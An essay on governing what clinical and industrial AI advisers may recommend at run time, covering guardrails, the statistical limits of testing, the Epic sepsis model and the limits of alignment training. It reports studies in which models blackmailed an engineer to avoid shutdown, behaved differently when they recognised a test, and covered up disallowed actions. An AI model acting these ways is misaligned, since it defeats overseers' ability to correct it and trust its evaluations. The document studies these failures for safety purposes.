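# Restricting what an AI system may recommend at run time in safety-critical decision support

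## What does it mean to govern an AI system's advice while it is running?

Runtime governance of AI advice means deciding, while a system is in use, which recommendations it may show its user, and enforcing that decision. It applies to decision support systems, which advise people such as doctors, plant operators and pilots, who then decide or act. Mistakes can injure people, so developers test these systems before release and train their models to behave well. A growing body of work treats control over individual recommendations as a further task that testing and training do not complete.

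### A dose without a kidney test

A hypothetical 78-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. He needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026) puts the lifetime risk of stroke without one at about one in three and reports that treatment reduces that risk by two thirds or more. Treatment also raises the risk of bleeding. A hospital system built on a large language model reads his record and proposes edoxaban, 60 mg once a day. The record is missing this year's kidney test, and the latest result is fourteen months old.

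About half of each edoxaban dose leaves the body through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors work it out with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL)

For this patient, the formula gives a clearance of roughly 60 divided by his creatinine. His old creatinine result was 1.0, which gives a clearance of 60 and, in Johner and Gencer's dosing table, a dose of 60 mg a day. If his creatinine has since risen to 1.5, his clearance is 40 and the dose halves. At 4.5, his clearance is 13 and the drug is not recommended. The system cannot tell from the rest of his record which of these three situations applies. Defaulting to the smaller dose would not solve the problem, since Johner and Gencer report that reducing the dose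 in patients who do not meet the criteria weakens the protection without making the drug safer.

Gaps like this are common. *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing* (Homan, Seeley and colleagues, 2024) examined the English health records of about 431,000 adults who were taking edoxaban or one of three related drugs in February 2023. Some 24,000 of them, nearly 6%, had no coded creatinine result from the past year. Another fifth had a creatinine result but no clearance calculated from it. Among patients with both atrial fibrillation and a clearance on record, 13.8% were on a dose other than the recommended one, usually too low. Decision support could help with these problems, and hospitals were already using it for some of them before language models arrived. The pilot trial in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*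 sent dosing alerts directly to the prescribers of two of these drugs.

The proposed 60 mg dose may well be correct, but nobody can tell from the record, so the system should not give it to the ward doctor tonight as a finished recommendation. It would be better for the system to name the missing test, request it, and refer the case to a pharmacist if treatment cannot wait. If a new test tomorrow shows a creatinine of 1.0, the system could then issue the same recommendation unchanged.

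What a system should be allowed to recommend depends on the user as well as the moment. A specialist weighing several options can interpret a provisional dose in a way that a patient reading it on a phone cannot. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* argues more generally that clinicians and patients differ in authority, expertise and exposure to harm, and that governance should differ accordingly.

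### Testing, training and restricting

Pre-deployment testing measures a system's behaviour on chosen cases before anyone relies on it. The hospital's model could do well in this testing and still fail this patient. If the test cases mirrored the English records, a model that gave the right dose to everyone with a recent creatinine result, and a wrong one to everyone without, would score about 94%. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes the general point that statistical certification can bound a system's behaviour over a distribution of cases but leaves open whether a particular decision should go ahead.

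Test scores can also overstate a model's ability to apply a rule to the facts of one patient, which is the skill this case needs. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) compared 28 language models on fixed medication questions and on versions in which the relevant patient facts changed. Scores were consistently higher on the fixed questions. One rule in the set lowers the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults with a clearance below 30. For a patient with only moderate impairment, one model first gave the answer that fitted the rule, then reversed it on the general grounds that the drug could build up.

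The hospital's model has also had careful model-level alignment, which is training that shapes what a model is disposed to say or do. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes this as changing the model's parameters from θ to θ′, which the model then uses to compute its answers. Alignment therefore affects answers widely, but it is an imprecise way to control the advice given for one patient on one night. Training makes a cautious answer more likely. It may well have taught this model to ask about kidney function, and if the model does ask, a further check has nothing to correct. But the hospital cannot count on the model asking. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*, a study of patient-facing models, reports that aligned systems frequently give agreeable answers to incomplete medical questions when they should notice the missing context.

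Output restriction is any mechanism that withholds, changes or redirects a recommendation before the user receives it. A check like this around a language model is usually called a guardrail. *Medi-Gemma* (2026), for instance, describes a clinical system in which one component tests each generated response against fixed safety rules before the clinician sees it. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, built a system with five rule-based checks. In its supervised mode, an output that the checks cannot verify goes to a clinician for review, and the user gets a deferral message. The researchers compare this to a pharmacist who queries a prescription with the doctor before dispensing it. Handing the case to a qualified person is called escalation, and whatever the system does when it may not give its recommendation is called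 its fallback.

Whether such a check would stop the edoxaban dose depends on how it is written. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, lets its checks approve, revise, veto or escalate a proposal, and forbids approval while any uncertainty is unresolved. That rule would hold back the dose, provided the system had been set up to treat a fourteen-month-old creatinine result as uncertainty.

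Two other published rules would probably let it through. The sample rule set for a dosing adviser in *The Missing Layer* (2026) blocks and escalates a recommendation if the check finds a known contraindication, but the check looks at allergies and current medicines, not missing tests. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment that never reached patients, the software removes anticoagulants from the available options when creatinine exceeds 3.0 mg/dL, using that reading as a stand-in where a better kidney estimate is unavailable. An outdated reading of 1.0 would pass. Nobody wrote either rule with this patient in mind, and a restriction catches only the cases its author anticipated.

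The same pattern appears in industry. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to chemical plant operators, scores the diagnosis and the proposed action separately. A model can correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still propose a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement. The framework accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor or when the step exceeds the system's authority level, meaning the range of recommendations its role allows.

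| | Pre-deployment testing | Model-level alignment | Output restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it judges** | Average behaviour over chosen cases | The model's general disposition | One recommendation, to one user, now |
| **When** | Before release, and again after major changes | During training | Between generation and display |
| **On what evidence** | Scores on test cases | Human ratings, example answers, written principles | The live record, including its gaps |
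| **Who can change it, and how fast** | Evaluators can add cases quickly, but the model stays as it was | The developer, by retraining, which is slow and costly | Whoever owns the rules, such as the hospital, without retraining |
| **How it typically fails** | The case at hand differs from the test cases | The trained habit does not show up in this case | Nobody wrote the needed rule, the check misreads the facts, or it blocks good advice |

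The fourth row gives much of the practical reason for keeping restriction separate from training. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports a small example from mental-health chatbots, in which a rule about crisis resources was ambiguous on self-harm. One clinician specified in writing that talk of self-harm should bring up the resources but disordered eating should not. The developers added that decision to the rule and ran the revised version over 294 conversations. Five verdicts changed, all from "pass" to "block with resources", and the team could identify the clause responsible. The experiment shows that a clinician can make a precise change without changing the model. It does not establish that the five new verdicts were clinically right, and a language model still had to extract the facts the rules applied to.

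Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, call this property "patch locality". Their running example is close to the edoxaban case. A hospital assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to stop a new medicine after a possible side effect, and the system holds the draft because the hospital has verified too little advice of that kind. In their design, a safety fix is a small, versioned update to the check, and the hospital can roll the update back.

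A hospital that buys a model from a vendor may not be able to change the model's training. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI advice to organisations, describes alignment as a limit on recommendations that the vendor controls and that may shift when the model is updated. The customer may be unable to get some recommendations however it words the request, and the unavailable recommendations may change from one month to the next.

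### Advice works through a person

Much of the current writing on runtime control concerns agents, AI systems that act directly, for example by sending payments or altering records. If a check blocks an agent's payment and the agent has no other route, no money moves. Blocking a recommendation may not prevent the treatment, because the ward doctor can still prescribe 60 mg of edoxaban from memory. The doctor can also ignore a correct recommendation that has passed every check. An output restriction controls what the doctor learns from the system, so it affects treatment only indirectly.

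Advice alone can cause harm. The US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after it gave harmful weight-loss advice to vulnerable users, as Reddy and Reddy recount in *Preventing Another Tessa*.

Having a professional review the advice before it affects the patient helps, but professionals can misread it too. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* observes that a language model can produce a sentence that reads like a guideline recommendation without the evidence review behind a real one. "Edoxaban 60 mg once daily" looks the same on screen whether it rests on this morning's blood test or last year's. A busy reader may also accept the advice because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists among current concerns about AI. The pharmacist who fills the prescription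 may lack the information needed to judge the dose. *Access to clinical data for direct oral anticoagulant prescriptions in community pharmacy* concludes that prescriptions for these drugs should consistently state the patient's kidney function and the reason for treatment.

Restricting advice differs from restricting actions, where the safe outcome is often that nothing happens. If a system withholds advice and shows a blank screen, a doctor could conclude that it found no problem. Designers therefore need to plan what the system shows instead as carefully as they plan what it blocks. The system can also give part of a recommendation. For example, "anticoagulation is indicated; dose awaits a kidney test" gives the doctor the part that is sound and explains why the dose is missing.

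### Unsettled terms

The terminology is still unsettled, and papers from 2026 use the same words for different things. Malomgré and Simoens use "governance" for the layer that allows, blocks, defers or escalates what a system proposes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses "inference-time governance" for regulating the computing power used to run models, and complains that the literature on the subject "talks past itself". "Alignment" commonly refers to what training does to a model, but *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) applies it to deciding which candidate actions may execute, without changing the model.

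Sources also differ in how they sort the measures by time. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) distinguishes training-time alignment, inference-time alignment (prompts, filters and guardrails that work while the model generates its output) and execution-time alignment, in which a separate process authorises an action before it takes effect. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) has four layers: governance objectives, design-time constraints, runtime controls, and assurance, meaning the logs and audits that come afterwards. Koch defines a runtime guardrail as a mechanism that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action during execution. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards by stage of development, into training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

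The three schemes classify the withheld edoxaban dose differently. It is an inference-time measure in the first, a runtime guardrail in Koch's if a recommendation counts as an action, and a deployment safeguard in the third. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) would exclude it, because that architecture governs what an agent may do and explicitly not what a model says. The distinction between generation and execution is of little use for advice anyway, because the system executes nothing. It is more useful to distinguish between judging the model and judging the recommendation about to appear.

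Either the model itself or a separate check can judge whether advice follows the rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents its rules as runtime governance and contrasts them with the merely probabilistic compliance that training produces. But it inserts those rules into the model's prompt. This has the advantage that an administrator can read and edit them without retraining, but compliance still depends on the model following its prompt, whereas a separate check on the finished dose does not.

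Many of these frameworks are proposals that have not been trialed. Koch describes the work as a position-plus-method paper, and Lavi illustrates the argument with an invented account suspension. Malomgré and Simoens supply running code but acknowledge that they cannot yet show evidence for all their use cases. Tallam measured the core of a policy engine but left testing a full system for later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, but safeguards differ in how well real-world use has proved them.

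Wu and colleagues tested their checks more extensively than most, on thousands of scenarios, many drawn from hospital encounters, though not on live care. An emergency physician reviewed a sample of the outputs that the checks had allowed and found that some contained potentially harmful errors of clinical reasoning that the rules were not designed to catch, including a misread laboratory result.

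## What can testing before deployment not establish?

Testing before release can show that bad recommendations are uncommon, but the number of test cases limits how low a rate it can establish. A hospital needs far more test cases than most people expect.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a hospital group runs its dosing adviser on n independent cases and a pharmacist finds no bad recommendation among them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a one-in-twenty chance:

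(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 3,000 test cases without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If it issues 10,000 recommendations a day, that rate would mean about ten bad ones a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 cases are too few to show that. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one bad recommendation a day would take 30,000 cases without a failure, or 2,500 hours of work if a pharmacist needs five minutes to judge each one.

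The bound is also much weaker for any one kind of patient. A test set of 3,000 that mirrored the English anticoagulant records would contain about 170 patients without a recent creatinine result, and finding no failures among them would only bound that group's failure rate at about 1.8%. If one patient in a thousand has both a recent kidney injury and no recent creatinine result, the test set will contain about three such patients, and finding no failures among three is compatible with a failure rate above 60%.

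Safety engineers encountered this limit long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion, a typical target for aircraft. At that rate, its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

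Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not make the approach practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. They extrapolated the trend and found the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft target. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

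Their analysis contains an exception that matters for advice. They give the expected test time as roughly

R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs the system receives per unit of time, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second. A system that received one input a day, and that testers could test at a tenth of a second per input, would reach the same target in 1.32 years. Decision support is closer to the slow system, since a computer can generate test answers much faster than a ward asks for them. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct. For a drug dose that often means a clinician, so R is minutes and not a tenth of a second.

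Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test record implies about the future. They showed that an observer with no other information, who has seen a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the probability of a further t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. If we count cases instead of hours, 3,000 clean recommendations give even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and the hospital group gets through that many in about seven hours. Stronger claims need strong prior grounds, such as long experience with a very similar design. In one of their examples, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test starts.

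Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a reliability figure from testing holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, because reliability depends on the environment as well as the product. They knew of no way to predict a product's reliability in one environment from a figure measured in another.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective by the same two researchers, says that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the test setup and the way answers were judged could be trusted. The paper also objects to readers taking fixed numerical limits from the researchers' earlier paper, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

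A dosing adviser may not need to meet an aircraft standard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give testing a larger role where the target is closer to one failure in a thousand. Even there, they call valid statistical testing very demanding, since testers must sample cases at random from real use, judge every answer correctly and see no failures. A hospital might accept one failure in a thousand for advice that a pharmacist will check, but not for advice that goes straight to a patient.

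### When conditions change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. It can change the failure rate even when the model stays the same. The imagined model that scored 94% on the English mix of patients went wrong only when a recent creatinine result was missing, so it would score 80% at a clinic where a fifth of patients lack one. The 3/n bound does not account for such a shift, because it assumes that test cases and live cases come from the same population.

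The Epic sepsis model is a well-documented hospital example, although dataset shift explains only part of what happened. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, a US vendor of health-record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

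In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time to only 183 of the patients it did identify.

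Some of the gap came from definitions. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. I think the problem lay more in what Epic tested than in how it ran the test, because it had largely measured whether the model could find sepsis that doctors had already found.

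Results also varied from hospital to hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. Nearly all the variation between results therefore reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies. A hospital could not have predicted from the average where in that range it would fall.

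In 2022 Epic released a second version, which performs considerably better and which hospitals can tune on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or give its staff far too many alerts. Even at the locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

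Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients. Under one of those definitions, the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

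Putting a system into use can itself cause a shift in the data. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that alerts may change when clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers identify sepsis in the records partly from those orders. They found no significant change in sepsis rates at their four sites, but an earlier model had already been sending alerts there, so the finding may not apply to a hospital introducing its first such system.

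### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the software of 1993, language models can pick up cues that a prompt comes from a test, and may answer differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises the evidence. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones substantially better than chance. Later work linked models' unprompted remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

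*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments across 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers framed requests as hypothetical. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, framing made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. Although most comparisons showed no clear effect and a hypothetical question is not quite a test, the result suggests that a model could answer differently about an invented patient than about a real one, and might even be less cautious about the invented one.

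Reading a model's output is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models using 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activations between the two gave a direction for scoring new prompts. In all six models, at the best layer, that score separated honesty-test questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7. Yet a second model, acting as judge, found no signs of awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs, and the internal score barely predicted which outputs would show any.

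This kind of internal difference may partly reflect subject matter, since test questions and everyday chats cover different topics, and it does not prove that a model acts on it. But evaluators already take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results looked unreliable.

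No simple correction turns a test score into an estimate of real-world performance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model's awareness of being tested is only correlated with refusal, and that this awareness comes in at least two variants, which go with opposite behaviour. It is not known whether these findings carry over to dosing advice. If they do, extra test cases will not help, because a model that treats every test case differently from a live one can pass 30,000 of them as easily as 3,000.

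### Testing the check, and testing in use

Someone who favours testing can reply that output restrictions have all the same problems. A restriction can miss bad advice or block good advice, and the hospital needs tests to learn how often it does either. To claim with 95% confidence that a restriction catches at least 99% of bad recommendations, the hospital must test it on about 300 of them and find that it catches every one. If the model produces one bad recommendation in a thousand, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 ordinary cases. Testers can write bad recommendations themselves, but these have to resemble the model's real mistakes. The hospital also cannot work out how often bad advice will get through by simply multiplying the model's failure rate by the restriction's, since both may fail on the same patients.

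Simple checks are easier to test. A rule that holds back an edoxaban dose when the latest creatinine result is more than twelve months old depends on a drug name and a date, and a tester can cover the cases around the boundary in an afternoon. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems that engineers can evaluate more easily. But these tests show only that the software follows the rule, not that twelve months is the right limit. The check also becomes harder to test if a language model has to find the date in a doctor's free-text notes.

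Testing can also continue after release. The hospital group could start with one ward that receives 100 recommendations a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that ward would see one bad recommendation every ten days, compared with ten a day across the whole group. If pharmacists check every recommendation for 300 days and find nothing wrong, the group has 30,000 cases and an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. Using real cases should also avoid much of the problem of models recognizing tests, provided the model cannot detect when someone is checking. Dutta and colleagues were more cautious still and ran the sepsis model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. This gathers evidence without exposing patients to bad advice, but it does not show how doctors will respond to the advice.

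Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formal version of staged release that they call bootstrapping. Suppose engineers have examined a design closely and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. So 10,000 hours of such tests can support a first year of limited use totalling 100,000 hours, and a first year without failures can support wider use in the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good prior grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Koopman that early users bear more risk, but argue that this is acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start.

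The prior confidence is hard to get for language models because it comes from understanding how a system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Without it, the hospital loses the tenfold multiplier and has only Littlewood and Strigini's even odds.

Monitoring also lets operators repair the faults they find. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot establish the level of safety that avionics requires. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise Bishop's statistical model as showing that finding and repairing faults in service can still improve long-run safety significantly, even when some repairs are imperfect. This works less well for dosing advice, because a stroke caused by too low a dose may come months later and nobody may connect it with the recommendation. Littlewood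 and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards restores confidence. Retraining a language model can change many answers at once, so the count of failure-free cases arguably starts again. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that machine-learning components will need expanded requirements for updates in the field. It also says manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before broad use begins.

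Suppose monitoring went on long enough to establish that exactly one recommendation in a thousand is bad. The hospital group would then expect about ten bad ones tomorrow, without knowing which ten. To stop them, a person or a program has to examine each case before the doctor sees the advice. Tests can measure how well a system makes that choice, as ADMITBench does, but the choice still has to be made on the live case. Testing and restricting sometimes overlap. For example, a pharmacist who reviews each recommendation before it reaches the ward both collects test data and restricts output.

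The second Epic model shows how testing and restriction can work together. Validation studies before release found that its scores were highly variable during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and Epic recommends disregarding those scores. Checking each patient's record for a blood count shows which of these early scores to disregard. This restriction also delays the first usable score for some patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that 30% of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan met the criteria for it before the model had produced a usable score.

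## What can training a model to behave well not establish?

Alignment training can make bad recommendations rarer, sometimes much rarer, but it does not establish that a particular recommendation is good. It also cannot give the model facts that arise after training, or a hospital's permission to offer a certain kind of advice.

### How training changes the odds

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Developers change those probabilities by training the model on examples of good answers, or by using a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the better of the model's own answers.

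In a common idealisation, training rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. *Behavioural feasible set* derives a formula of this form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential never reaches zero, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

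Suppose that, given a record like the edoxaban patient's, a model without this training proposes a dose straight away 20% of the time and asks for a kidney test the other 80%. Training that multiplies the odds of asking by 100 cuts the 20% to about 0.25%. But if the imagined hospital group issues 10,000 recommendations a day and 6% of them concern patients with no recent creatinine result, it will still get about three unsupported dose recommendations every two days. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but a slightly different wording in the record can still change which token is most likely.

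Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, and that a few stylistic words can cause much of the narrowing. In one experiment, a large unaligned model wrote most of each answer, and a small aligned model supplied single words where the large one was uncertain. Most of those words came early, and they were enough to narrow the range of likely text for the rest of the answer.

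Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that developers do not program AI assistants like normal software. A program that applies the twelve-month creatinine rule gives the same result every time it reads the same date, but training a model to follow the rule does not guarantee this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for instance, analyses reinforcement learning by measuring how common a trait becomes in a model and which training pressures make it more common. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proposing an answer from controlling whether to commit to it, verify it or abstain. Training makes bad proposals less likely, but it does not check any particular proposal against the evidence.

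### How well training carries over

The 0.25% in the example also depends on the hospital's cases resembling the ones in training. Anthropic's attempt to fix a serious failure in its own models shows how much this resemblance can matter.

In 2025, researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but in the dilemmas the model was using software tools such as email.

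The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did equally well. It contained about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers used stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically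 about blackmail. Gains from this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning.

I find this encouraging for decision support because the most efficient training data consisted of advice. The result suggests that a model can learn reasons that apply in situations very different from its training examples. But the tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so unsafe clinical advice needs to be measured separately.

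Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases close to the test can make the test misleading. Such training lowered the misbehaviour rate on that test without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and scored near zero for blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5 scored 0%, but the researchers say this result reflects their current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations.

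Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic about training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if good generalisation is possible but not yet routine. Lindsey's remark is a judgement, not a measured rate, but it comes from a team that investigates real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less than before about whether its training held in a particular case.

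The results may be uneven partly because models can learn different things from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. A hospital that inspected only the fine-tuning examples therefore could not tell which values a model had adopted.

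### Limits that come with the model

Alignment can also be so rigid that it rules out advice a customer has good reason to want. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements argues that this already happens. The "feasible set" is the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce given its vendor's training, whatever prompts the customer tries.

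Park represents the limit as a budget for how far the model's answers can move from their usual pattern, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model normally picks its favoured option with probability p, then getting it to favour the alternative takes a budget of at least

−½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. So a model that almost always gives the same answer is much harder to shift than one that usually does.

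Park wrote 20 business scenarios, each with two options, to test whether such limits matter in practice. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, which serves its commercial goals, or stop and find the source, which fits the safety values that vendors publish. The other scenarios concerned honesty, privacy, fairness, customers' autonomy and the welfare of third parties.

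Each model answered every scenario 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders demanding profit, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen the commercial option. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the cautious option at least half the time under neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured the cautious option at first | Reversals under pressure |
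|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models chose the cautious option in every neutral run. Neither reversed in any scenario about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Claude's only reversal concerned whether to give long-term contractors employee status when the company faced bankruptcy.

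In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked five groups with competing claims on a company. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After alignment, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. The overall imbalance between the groups hardly changed, so alignment had changed the model's priorities without making it neutral.

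I think Park concludes too much from the reversal counts. A demand for higher profits is a poor reason to keep producing food with rising contamination, so a model may be right not to reverse its answer. None of the three pressures adds a fact about the hazard, such as a retest showing that the laboratory's instrument was faulty. Ignoring a fact like that would be a much more worrying kind of rigidity, and the experiment did not test for it.

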